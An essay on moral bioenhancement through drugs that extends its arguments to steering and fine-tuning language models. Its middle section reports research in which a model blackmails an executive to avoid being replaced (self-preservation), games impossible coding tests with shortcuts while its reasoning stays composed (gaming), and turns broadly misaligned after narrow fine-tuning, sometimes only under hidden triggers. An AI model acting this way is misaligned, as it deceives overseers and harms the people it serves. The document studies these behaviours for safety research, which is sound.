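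One difficulty is that people do not always do what they say they would. Terbeck and Francis describe an experiment that Francis and others ran with the footbridge case. Most people said they would not push the man when they read about the case, but most did push him when they stood on a virtual bridge and had to make the pushing movement. People also approve of the sacrifice more readily when the question is worded in terms of saving lives rather than killing.

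Good and bad motives can also produce the same answer. A person may approve of the push because five lives matter more than one, or because he doesn't much mind killing. People with antisocial traits are more likely to approve of it, but a drug that reduces approval doesn't necessarily make people less antisocial. It could just as well have changed the minds of those who reluctantly thought the sacrifice was right, and citalopram had its strongest effect on empathic people.

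The experiments also tested single doses, mostly on healthy young people, whereas patients take these drugs for months or years. Terbeck and Francis mention speculation that propranolol's effect on aggression fades with time while its effect on the heart persists. They also cite a review of SSRIs' effects on mood, which has been studied far more than morality. The review found the drugs effective in severe depression but not in mild or moderate cases, so a person's starting point seems to matter for mood too.

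### What the reviews concluded

Levy and colleagues were more concerned about the drugs people already take than about future moral enhancers. They found an "ethically mixed picture", in which the same drug could improve conduct in some ways and worsen it in others. Their clearest cases involve pramipexole, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that has caused pathological gambling and compulsive sexual behaviour in some patients. A court acquitted one man of downloading child pornography because it attributed his behaviour to the drug. The strongest evidence that a pill can transform someone's conduct outside the laboratory therefore comes from a harmful effect.

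Smaller effects could add up across many users, as with the contraceptive pill. Levy and colleagues trace climate change, poverty and war largely to minor moral failings, which a widely used drug might make slightly better or worse. This is an argument for research, but it gives no reason to expect that the overall effect would be good.

Later reviewers were more negative. In 2017, Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine examined seven techniques, including drugs and brain stimulation, and concluded that moral enhancement was not feasible in the near future because the available techniques either had no morally enhancing effect or made people worse. Scientific American's *"Moral Enhancement" Is Science Fiction, not Science Fact* discusses some of the same candidates, including oxytocin and stimulants. Terbeck and Francis gave their view in the subtitle "We Should If We Could, But We Can't".

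Terbeck and Francis's main reason is that the brain works through complex networks, so no drug will ever have only one effect. They compare the handful of drug studies on morality with the more than 800 animal studies that preceded human use of one type of experimental anxiety drug. Every useful medicine has side effects, so this cannot rule out moral enhancement altogether, but it does undermine arguments, like Douglas's, that begin by imagining a pill without any. As they say, the decision has to weigh the effects against the side effects, and nobody can do that for morality until psychologists can measure it reliably.

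### The objection from context

These findings reflect a general problem that would matter even if the experiments had been much larger. What a person ought to do depends on the circumstances, but a drug that strengthens one motive strengthens it in every situation the person meets while the drug lasts. Some of the person's conduct will therefore get worse, because the motive was already strong enough in some of those situations.

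A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a man inflicts a harm only when the benefit exceeds the harm multiplied by w, the weight he gives to harm. In one case, he can gain 6 units for himself by doing 10 units of harm to a stranger, which would be wrong. In another, he can fine a cheat 10 units to prevent losses of 12 units to other people, which would be right.

| Weight on harm (w) | Harm a stranger by 10 to gain 6 | Fine a cheat 10 to prevent losses of 12 |
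|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 is less than 6, so he does it (wrong) | 5 is less than 12, so he does it (right) |
| 1 | 10 is more than 6, so he refrains (right) | 10 is less than 12, so he does it (right) |
| 1.5 | 15 is more than 6, so he refrains (right) | 15 is more than 12, so he refrains (wrong) |

A dose that adds 0.5 to w improves the judgement of a callous man who starts at 0.5 but worsens that of a decent man who starts at 1. If the 2010 result on empathy is correct, citalopram would be worse, because it would raise the decent man's w and barely change the callous man's.

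Children who are taught to be kind will sometimes be kind to the wrong person, but nobody concludes that parents should not teach kindness. To show that moral enhancement is impossible, the critic therefore needs a further premise, that education can teach *when* to be kind, while a drug only adjusts how strongly someone feels. This is plausible for the drugs in these experiments, but it may not hold for someone who uses her judgement to correct for the drug's effects, as a soft-hearted judge learns to correct for her sympathy.

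Defenders can also answer with Douglas's definition, under which a change is a moral enhancement if the person's motives can be expected to be better overall. A change that makes a violent man slightly too lenient can easily meet that standard. The objection then amounts to the point that one can't know whether a drug will improve someone without knowing how strong the relevant motive already is and what situations he is likely to meet. Levy and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

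The objection is much stronger against the universal enhancement that Persson and Savulescu once compared with fluoride in water than against Douglas's example of Smith, who knows his own faults and takes a pill for them. A doctor might learn enough about one patient who keeps getting into fights, but no government could learn enough about everyone in a population.

### Agar's argument from imbalance

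In 2015 the philosopher Nicholas Agar raised a related worry. He argued that moral judgement draws on several capacities, such as empathy and the ability to reason about what people are owed, and that in most people these keep one another in check. Strengthening one of them well beyond the normal human range, without strengthening the others to match, is likely to produce worse judgements even though the capacity is a good one. Agar was less worried about moral therapy, which brings a defective capacity up to the normal level, because there is plenty of experience of how people with normal capacities behave and none of how people would behave with superhuman empathy and ordinary powers of reasoning.

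The ultimatum game gives a modest example of such an imbalance, although Agar does not draw this inference himself. Volunteers on citalopram recognised unfair offers as well as before, but they became more reluctant to hurt the proposer, and their willingness to act against unfairness did not increase to match. The experiment did not push anyone beyond the human range, so imbalance may also be a problem for milder interventions than the ones Agar feared.

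Persson and Savulescu can reply that they propose only to make people who are less moral by nature more like those who are more moral, not to create superhuman virtue. The more moral people already exist and show no obvious imbalance. This answers the objection that the results of enhancement are unknown, but only if the drug copies the whole character. A kind and sensible woman may have both great empathy and the firmness to control it, and a drug that gave a weak man her level of empathy would not also give him that firmness.

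They can also question whether normal capacities are balanced, since they think ordinary people's concern is already too narrow. If so, leaving the present balance alone has drawbacks too, and a shift towards greater concern might correct an imbalance instead of creating one. This is a fair objection to treating the average person as a standard, but neither citalopram nor propranolol has been shown to shift the balance in the right direction.

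Another answer to Agar's objection is to strengthen several capacities together, or to improve control rather than strengthen feeling, as Earp, Douglas and Savulescu preferred. Either approach would meet the objection in principle, but it would require far more precision than a pill that raises serotonin across the brain can provide. Someone would also still have to decide what the right balance is.

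## Dose, context and side effects in edited models

Citalopram made people more reluctant to hurt others, but it also made them less willing to punish unfair treatment. Steering and fine-tuning can have similarly mixed effects. Engineers can study these effects more closely than doctors can study a drug's, because they can set the strength of an edit exactly and record the activations it changes.

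### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) is the nearest thing to a trial of a mood-altering drug on a language model. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each one. They fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and used the pattern characteristic of each emotion as that emotion's vector. Anthropic notes that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

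The researchers checked that the vectors reflected more than particular words. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers changed only the size of the dose. As it rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors also predicted which of 64 activities the model would prefer, and steering with a pleasant emotion while the model read an option strengthened its preference for that option. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including a story character's. Steering one might therefore change how the model portrays other people as well as how it acts.

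One experiment tested whether the model would blackmail someone. The model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials across a set of such scenarios, although the released version rarely does so. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme responses, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

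Anger had a less regular effect. A moderate amount increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Someone who measured only blackmail might have wrongly concluded that the highest dose fixed the problem. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, apparently because the model hesitated less. This resembles the imbalance Agar feared in people, since reducing a trait that sounds like a defect also removed a restraint.

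Anger may also be useful. The "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help keeping young, poorer customers with "high-spending behavior" engaged. If that activity contributes to the model's objections, subtracting the vector to prevent blackmail could make the model more willing to help exploit people.

A second set of experiments gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. The test lists all shared a mathematical property, and the model used this to write a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt and fell once the shortcut worked. Steering with "desperate" increased such cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

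Reducing "calm" led the model to cheat and write outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating by just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a supervisor who read only the text would have seen no sign of the edit's effect.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, an independent case study, found a similar pattern in a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. The model chose blackmail about two-thirds of the time in one scenario, and moving its activations between "desperate" and "calm" raised or lowered that rate. The direction that most obviously reflected the model's decision was hard to steer, so a direction that reveals what a model will do doesn't necessarily control it.

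Making a model calmer may also make it more sycophantic. *The geometry of yes*, which summarises other results from the emotion study, reports that pleasant emotions such as "loving", "happy" and "calm" were linked to sycophancy, and that suppressing them made the model less sycophantic but harsher. This fits the finding that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic. Developers should therefore check for sycophancy after adding calm to prevent cheating, and for harshness after removing affection to prevent sycophancy.

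### The arithmetic of entanglement

Such trade-offs can arise from entanglement, where traits overlap inside a model, so that changing one changes another. In the earlier worked example, adding half of the vector v = (2, 0, −1) moved an activation from (1, 3, 2) to (2, 3, 1.5), which raised its position along v by 1.12. Suppose that v represents warmth, and that a second trait, frankness, lies along u = (−1, 0, 0). Because u has a length of 1, the activation's position along u is the sum of the products of their matching components.

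Before steering: 1 × (−1) + 3 × 0 + 2 × 0 = −1

After steering: 2 × (−1) + 3 × 0 + 1.5 × 0 = −2

Frankness has fallen by 1, although the engineer meant to change only warmth, because the first number in the activation contributes to both traits. A trait along (0, 1, 0) would not have changed. The side effect grows with the dose, so at a steering strength of 1.5 instead of 0.5, frankness would fall by 3.

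The engineer could remove the overlap by subtracting the part of v along u. That leaves (0, 0, −1), which doesn't affect frankness. But at a strength of 0.5 it raises warmth by only 0.22, a fifth of the original effect. To recover the full 1.12, the engineer has to raise the strength to 2.5, which moves the activation more than twice as far as before and may cause other side effects.

The study of 67 behaviours found that overlap between vectors is only a rough guide to side effects. This is because real activations contain thousands of numbers, and later layers transform them further.

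### Inputs and traits that resist steering

An average effect can also hide cases where steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each test question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. For example, a model that prefers immediate rewards would choose $10 now over $100 next week. Braun built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, measuring how far it shifted the model's preference between the two answers.

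The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the questions they made the intended answer less likely. The share ranged from 3 per cent for some behaviours to 50 per cent for others. Making an answer less likely doesn't always change which answer the model gives, so steering may have reversed fewer than a third of its choices. Still, a vector that works on average may not work for a particular user.

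Braun traced the failures to the averaging that produces a steering vector, which works well only if the differences between activations point in similar directions. Suppose the difference is (3, 0) for half of the questions and (−1, 0) for the rest. The average is (1, 0), which points the wrong way for the second half. Behaviours were easier to steer when their differences agreed more closely and when the two sets of activations overlapped less. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, including adding instructions and examples. None was clearly best, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour.

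Whether steering fails also depends on the input. In the experiments reported in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common failure occurred when the prompt's activation already pointed against the steering direction. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model does not represent the relevant concept for that prompt. Between 10 and 35 per cent of failures looked just like successes on every diagnostic measure used.

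Some traits are harder to steer than others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering against simple instructions on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Another model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed each behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
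| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can adjust a general tendency but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The high score for personality traits is encouraging for anyone hoping to improve a model's character. The score for misaligned behaviour is less encouraging, because it shows that the same technique can readily make a model worse. Steering strengthened hallucination by more than 60 points compared with instructions.

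### Loss of coherence at high strength

Increasing the dose doesn't reliably overcome this resistance. In Bas and Novak's experiments, most traits peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then weakened, while coherence and relevance to the user's question fell as strength increased. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence across all trials, compared with about 88 for answers produced with instructions. That average probably overstates the loss of coherence from careful steering, because a developer would avoid the strengths that did the most damage.

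*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) explains the limit theoretically. Beyond a certain strength, the vector can overwhelm the prompt, so the model gives nearly the same output whatever the user asks. The paper recommends finding this point first and then searching for the best strength below it. Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty and compassion, and applying the same push throughout made its text less coherent at higher strengths.

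Standard tests can miss this damage. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered two models towards and away from six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour. For every trait except hallucination, scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by no more than half a percentage point, even at steering strengths that made the models' writing incoherent. Each answer on a multiple-choice test is a single letter, so a model can pass without being able to write a coherent paragraph.

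Izawa and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They steered only three of a layer's attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, instead of changing the layer's full activation. This produced the intended traits with much less loss of coherence. But the experiments measured traits and coherence, and a model can remain coherent while acquiring a second trait that nobody tested for.

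### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can have much broader side effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) discovered one by accident, which they analyse in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. Nothing in the data concerned violence or politics. Yet when users asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes recommended violence as a way to make quick money, advised users to electrocute themselves or claimed that AI should enslave humans. Models trained this way also became less truthful, answering only 47.4 per cent of questions correctly on a test of common misconceptions.

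In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task produces misconduct well outside that task. Researchers have caused it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that steering a model with a vector derived from one narrow task can also cause harmful behaviour in many unrelated areas.

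The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 bad datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. Their score is the increase in a model's rate of misconduct divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a model whose rate of deception rises from 50 to 70 per cent scores 0.4, because the rate rose by 20 of a possible 50 points. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to the models' size.

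Qwen3.8-27B's score, the lowest, is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have had less effect on this model because of its unusual design. Ministral's score, the highest, may be inflated, because the model also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability and some of its bad answers may have been mistakes rather than misconduct. But lost ability can't explain the overall pattern, because most of the models kept their abilities, and control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in misconduct.

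A single misalignment score also hides differences in the kinds of misconduct models engage in. Most earlier studies used the original eight questions from Betley's team, such as how to make a quick buck. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct. Deception was the easiest kind to overlook. For example, Gemma-4-31B had a low overall score of 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception.

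### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the model already represents a malicious character, learned from human writing, and that bad examples strengthen this representation. Another is that the model learns the intention implied by the data, since an assistant that silently inserts security flaws presumably wants to harm its users. A third is that it is easier to train a model to behave badly in general than to behave badly on just one task.

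Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is a predictable form of generalisation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmful answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmful answers always decreased with distance. Models that the researchers had only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

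Open-ended questions could explain part of the correlation, because they were closer to the training data in the three bad-advice datasets and leave a model more freedom to say something harmful. But the same pattern appeared with insecure code, where open-endedness could not explain it. The results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a single evil character. They are compatible with the weaker view that fine-tuning creates a bad character that appears mainly in certain contexts.

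Li and colleagues also found that a remedy for one model can be harmful in another. They fine-tuned two identical copies of a model, one on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code. After training, 4.48 per cent of the medical-advice copy's answers were misaligned. Removing a "misalignment direction" found in that copy reduced the figure to 1.30 per cent, but removing one found in the insecure-code copy raised it to 15.28 per cent.

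*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. Its experiments produced the effect but showed that it was sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure it almost at once, but the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The apparent cure was largely an artefact of length, so developers should be wary of both alarming and reassuring results from a single dataset.

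### Remedies that can hide the problem

Developers might dilute bad data with good data, or train a model on good data afterwards. They might also use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that permits the bad behaviour, such as "cheating is allowed in this exercise". Training then puts less pressure on the model to cheat in general. Preventative steering has a similar aim but works on the model's activations.

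Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested all three remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20 per cent that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a user's complaint about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The model had learned to give harmful answers in fish-related contexts, even outside recipes.

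Mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation produced a larger gap. Even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When the researchers told it to write its answers in a format that resembled the training code, the figure rose to 25 per cent. It was still 22.3 per cent when only 20 per cent of the data was insecure code. GPT-4.1 reached 43.3 per cent with the 90 per cent mixture.

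Code-like prompts could also bring out some misconduct after further training on 10,000 good conversations. With inoculation prompting, instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misconduct even if they had the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues found that the remedies still helped, as they often eliminated misconduct in ordinary conversations and reduced it in the others. Inoculation also worked better when the models trained on their own answers, or on answers that included reasoning.

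Removing bad examples by hand may not be enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. Training another model on these sequences could make it misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed any that contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and a person inspecting the rest would have found nothing objectionable.

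### What tests can find and what they miss

These experiments allowed more control than any drug trial could. Domingues and colleagues compared 104 edited models with their originals, and almost every edited model also had a control trained on the same prompts. Researchers could put a model in a position to commit blackmail without endangering anyone, then repeat the scenario with more or less desperation. The model carried over no practice or memory from one trial to the next.

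Engineers can also observe a model's internal activity while it acts. Increased activation of the "desperate" vector can alert them to cheating that isn't visible in the model's text, and Anthropic proposes monitoring emotion vectors for this purpose. But *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, points out that although researchers can inspect every component of a language model, the principles by which the components work together remain unclear.

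Rare failures are harder to catch in testing. Suppose an edited model behaves badly in one conversation in 10,000. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen conversations has about a 74 per cent chance of missing the problem (0.9999^3,000), yet the model would misbehave in about 10,000 of every 100 million conversations. Clinical trials can miss rare side effects for the same reason.

Larger tests help only if they include the conditions that cause the failure. An engineer could ask the model trained on fish recipes about road trips indefinitely without discovering how it responds to questions about fishing trips. Developers who know the training data can write test questions that resemble it, as Dubiński and colleagues did. This works less well when nobody knows which examples were harmful, as with the number sequences.

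The scoring is imperfect too, because most of these studies used other models as judges. Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. That is enough to detect large average changes, but it makes the scores unreliable for individual answers.

### The context objection applied to models

The objection to citalopram was that people should act differently in different circumstances, while a drug strengthens the same motive in all of them. Models should also act differently in different circumstances, and a fixed steering vector almost literally strengthens the same motive in all of them, because it pushes every activation equally far in the same direction. The objection therefore applies unchanged to ordinary steering. The experiments with anger and calm show how an engineer can improve one kind of conduct while worsening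 another.

The second premise doesn't hold for conditional steering and fine-tuning, because both can change a model's behaviour in some situations but not others. In this respect fine-tuning resembles education, which critics of moral bioenhancement praise for teaching people *when* to be kind. But the boundary a model learns may differ from the one its developers intended. The model trained on poisonous recipes, for example, learned to distinguish between contexts by being harmful when the subject was the sea. A modified form of the objection therefore still applies, because developers can't be sure in which situations an edit will change the model's behaviour.

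Developers can measure how strong a motive is before steering a model, as Anthropic did with blackmail, and then adjust the dose for that model. This answers the objection that one can't know how strong the motive was to begin with. But one set of weights may serve millions of users, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about the situations the model will encounter.

That uncertainty is smaller for a model with a narrow job, so whether an edit counts as an enhancement by Douglas's definition depends partly on the model's use. Making a programming assistant calmer might qualify, because the main danger there is cheating under pressure. The same edit would need much stronger evidence in a model that advises people on their plans, because it might make the model flatter them more.

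## The objection that drugs bypass a person's reasons

Some philosophers would object to a moral drug even if it were safe, precise and suited to every situation, because it would change what people value or do without engaging their capacity to assess reasons. A person can't reject a pill's effect on the amygdala the way they can reject an argument that a prejudice is unfair.

A good test case is James, a district court judge described in Douglas's *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. James works in a multi-ethnic area but grew up in a racist environment, and he knows that the emotional reactions he acquired as a child still affect his thinking. When a defendant is African-American, he is more inclined to recommend a harsh sentence and to address the jury in a way that suggests guilt. A drug would reduce this bias, but he would learn nothing about fairness from taking it.

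### Harris on feeling and reasoning

John Harris distrusts drugs that change people's feelings directly. In *What it is to be Good* (Harris 2013), he complains that some people want to use chemicals "to by-pass reason" and make unreflective sympathy the basis of morality. He had been defending human enhancement for more than 30 years when he made this objection, and he welcomes drugs that improve people's thinking. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, an overview of the field, places him in a relative minority, with Douglas, Savulescu and Crockett on the other side.

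Harris starts from the fact that something can feel right without being right. Anyone who cares about acting well will therefore want to check their feelings, and he holds that only reasoning can do this. He borrows a point from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates argues that knowing the gods love something doesn't tell us why it ought to be loved. Similarly, feeling sympathy for someone doesn't tell us whether the sympathy is appropriate. For Harris, a moral judgement is a conclusion reached by weighing alternatives, so someone who does good by accident has not been moral, just as a walker who happens to see a black swan has not been doing science.

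Harris gives two historical examples in which sympathy would have misled people. When the plague reached the Derbyshire village of Eyam in 1665, the villagers quarantined themselves to protect the rest of the county, and more than 260 of about 350 died. Harris doubts that they would have done so if a drug had conditioned them to put sympathy for the people in front of them first. His second example is the German air raid on Coventry in 1940. In Harris's version, Churchill had at least five hours' warning from decoded signals, but evacuating the city might have revealed that the Allies had broken the German codes, which could have led to far more deaths later. Historians dispute that version, but the dilemma would work just as well if it were invented.

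Harris concludes that a drug is not strictly a moral enhancement if it makes people "better doers yet worse thinkers". A drug that blocked thoughts of violence, for example, would only incapacitate its users, because they could no longer choose good over bad. He also fears that if people could not ask whether what feels right is actually right, they could not resist a totalitarian government.

Eyam and Coventry are good evidence against relying on sympathy, and they add to the case against drugs like oxytocin. They have little bearing on James, because his drug would weaken an old feeling that already distorts his judgement rather than give him a strong new one that he had to check.

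### Douglas's reply

In an earlier paper, Harris argued that aversion to a racial group differs from aversion to spiders because it probably rests on false beliefs, and that the most obvious remedy for false beliefs is education and better reasoning. He would accept a drug that reduced xenophobia by improving cognition, since its users would then recognize for themselves that the stereotypes were false.

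Douglas answers that some racial aversion seems not to depend on stereotypes. He cites research in which people's implicit bias was uncorrelated with their stereotyped beliefs. Even if a false belief did cause an aversion, a treatment could reduce the aversion without correcting the belief. Painkillers relieve pain without removing its cause. Therapists treat a fear of spiders by exposing the patient to increasingly spider-like things, and the fear can fade while the patient still believes spiders are poisonous.

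Douglas's more important point is that emotions can obstruct reasoning. James already knows that a defendant's race is no reason for a longer sentence. His aversion gets in the way, perhaps by making the prosecution's evidence seem stronger than it is, and a drug that weakened the aversion would let him decide the sentence on the reasons he already accepts. The drug itself would bypass his reasoning, but his reasoning would improve as a result. Douglas adds that emotions also help people develop rational abilities. People who enjoy mathematics are more likely to become good at it, and even Kant, who thought that morality came from reason, accepted rewards and punishments as a way to instil the discipline that moral reasoning requires.

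In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) likewise reply to Harris that effective moral bioenhancement requires moral reasoning and does not undermine it. If James were less biased, he would still have to hear the evidence and apply the law.

Douglas also points out that people already manage their emotions without reasoning them away. A man who keeps cheating on his partners might avoid the bar where he is tempted. Someone who feels too little for the global poor might increase his sympathy by setting his television to flash images of poverty too briefly for him to notice. Douglas thinks the first strategy is plainly acceptable and the second probably is too, though some people may find it troubling.

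In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) reports Harris's reply that these strategies involve "cognitive mediation", because the man understands cause and effect and chooses the strategy for reasons. Pugh finds the reply weak, since anyone who freely takes a moral drug could say the same. James would take his because he wants to be fair. There is also no such mediation if someone else imposes the strategy. Pugh's example is a naval prison that painted its holding cells pink after studies suggested that the colour reduces aggression. Violent confrontations fell, but the paint gave the prisoners no reason to be peaceful, and they had not chosen it. Harris would have to say whether the paint threatened their freedom, and if not, why a drug would.

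Harris and Douglas are partly talking about different stages. James has reasons for taking the drug, the drug then works without giving him reasons to change, and afterwards he may respond to reasons better or worse than before. Only the second stage bypasses his reasons. Anyone who raises the objection needs to explain why that stage matters even when James chose to take the drug himself and ends up thinking more clearly.

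### What makes an intervention direct

Anything that changes a mind also changes a brain, so the suggestion that direct interventions act on the brain and indirect ones on the mind doesn't separate the two. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?*, argue that the distinction between direct and indirect means matters only because it roughly matches the distinction between passive and active interventions. An active intervention, such as therapy, works only if the person makes a psychological effort, while a passive one brings about the change by itself. Some fall in between, such as neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to alter it. In a later exchange with Christoph Bublitz, Focquaert and Schermer agreed that even talk therapy first affects a person through a physical process in the brain.

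They see two dangers in passive interventions. The person may lose the ability to withdraw consent during the treatment, and the change may be so abrupt, drastic or well hidden that it disrupts his sense of who he is. If James worked on his prejudice with a therapist, he could stop after any session if he disliked what he was becoming. If a drug changed him overnight, he would already be different by the time he could decide whether to continue. This worry is more serious for some traits than others. Few people would expect James to miss his racial aversion, but a drug that made him less ambitious or less loyal might remove the values he would have used to judge the change.

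Focquaert and Schermer would still permit passive interventions with safeguards. In an online symposium on their paper, they suggested warning people about sudden changes beforehand and counselling them afterwards, so that they could reflect on the change and perhaps endorse it. Gaus, in *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement*, objected that such participation is "either rare or worthless". If it is rare, a rule favouring active interventions would also count against much of ordinary upbringing.

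Bublitz cares more about control than about effort. An argument can change a person only through his own mental processes, so he can resist it. A drug bypasses those processes, so on the view Bublitz shares with Merkel, its results reflect less of who the person is. As Pugh describes his position, Bublitz accepts that people may use force to stop a murderer, because the freedom to carry out a murder is worth little. But he thinks the freedom to form one's own choices is far more valuable, and that moral enhancement could threaten it.

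This defence of mental freedom explains why many people would rather have a stranger block their way than alter their wishes. The defence is strongest when the stranger acts without permission. But James wants more control over his sentencing, and the drug may give it to him.

### Improving judgement instead of particular motives

Schaefer would avoid the problem by aiming for enhancements that don't dictate what people conclude. He opposes what he calls direct enhancements, especially if a government runs them. They could suppress the moral disagreement needed to challenge conventional wisdom. They could also lead people to accept a moral claim because the enhancer had chosen it rather than because it was the most reasonable one. Schaefer would prefer to help people reason logically, clarify their concepts and overcome cognitive biases. He would also let them work on weakness of will, the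 failure to do what they themselves think best.

They do not guarantee good conduct either. *Moral Neuroenhancement* mentions the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, whose moral beliefs were firm but false, so the weaker his will was, the better. Schaefer accepts such exceptions but argues that stronger wills would improve conduct in most cases.

James's drug is hard to classify in Schaefer's terms. It can be described as reducing racial aversion, which is a particular motive, or as removing a distortion from how James weighs evidence, which is the sort of change Schaefer recommends. The second description fits better if the drug leaves open which verdicts James will reach. It would not fit a drug that made him fond of African-American defendants, because that fondness would push him towards leniency whatever they had done.

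A similar view underlies Earp, Douglas and Savulescu's preference for improving control over empathy instead of increasing it. Strengthening a function, which is one common definition of enhancing it, does not always help. More sensitive hearing, for example, is a disadvantage in a noisy room, where it would be more useful to pick out faint sounds and shut out loud ones as needed. Earp and colleagues therefore count a change as a moral enhancement only if it makes someone a better moral agent, or can reasonably be expected to. They think there would be strong reasons against any enhancement that impaired rational deliberation.

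Earp and colleagues would also have drugs assist moral learning instead of replacing it. Robert Sparrow had objected that a reader of Tolstoy learns reasons to be less judgemental, whereas a person who takes a pill merely has different sentiments. They ask about someone who reads Tolstoy while taking a pill that makes the moral lessons clearer. Earp and colleagues set three conditions for such a drug: people should use it alongside established forms of moral education, it should leave them able to reflect critically on any insights it produces, and they should give valid consent after thorough research into its risks. They do not claim that any existing drug meets all three.

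In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues use the same idea to answer the complaint that enhancement makes moral self-improvement too easy to deserve much credit. They argue that the complaint has less force when a technology only assists the person. Their examples are psychedelic drugs taken as part of moral learning, virtual reality that builds empathy, and an AI that questions its user as Socrates might.

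James could take his drug while he and a colleague reviewed his old cases, so that he saw the pattern in his sentencing and understood how it arose. This would answer Sparrow's point about Tolstoy, but only because the review would supply the reasons. The approach is also risky, because a drug that makes a moral lesson more compelling could do the same for propaganda. The condition about critical reflection guards against this, but it may be hard to enforce, because someone under the influence of a drug would have trouble telling whether he is still thinking critically.

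### The comparison with moral education

Parents punish small children for hitting and praise them for sharing long before the children can assess the reasons. Hardly anyone thinks this is wrong, so bypassing a person's reasons cannot be wrong in itself. Walker, who defended selecting embryos for virtue, calls this kind of argument "companions in innocence". Earp and colleagues make the same point against Schaefer, noting that adults often instil values in children without first explaining why.

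The argument can also be used against other objections. Sparrow objects that a government could not promote moral bioenhancement while staying neutral between ideas of a good life. Huang, in *Who's afraid of Perfectionist Moral Enhancement*, replies that the same standard might rule out compulsory moral education.

Levy's parity principle generalizes the idea. It puts the burden of proof on critics of moral drugs, but they can still look for an ethically relevant difference between drugs and education.

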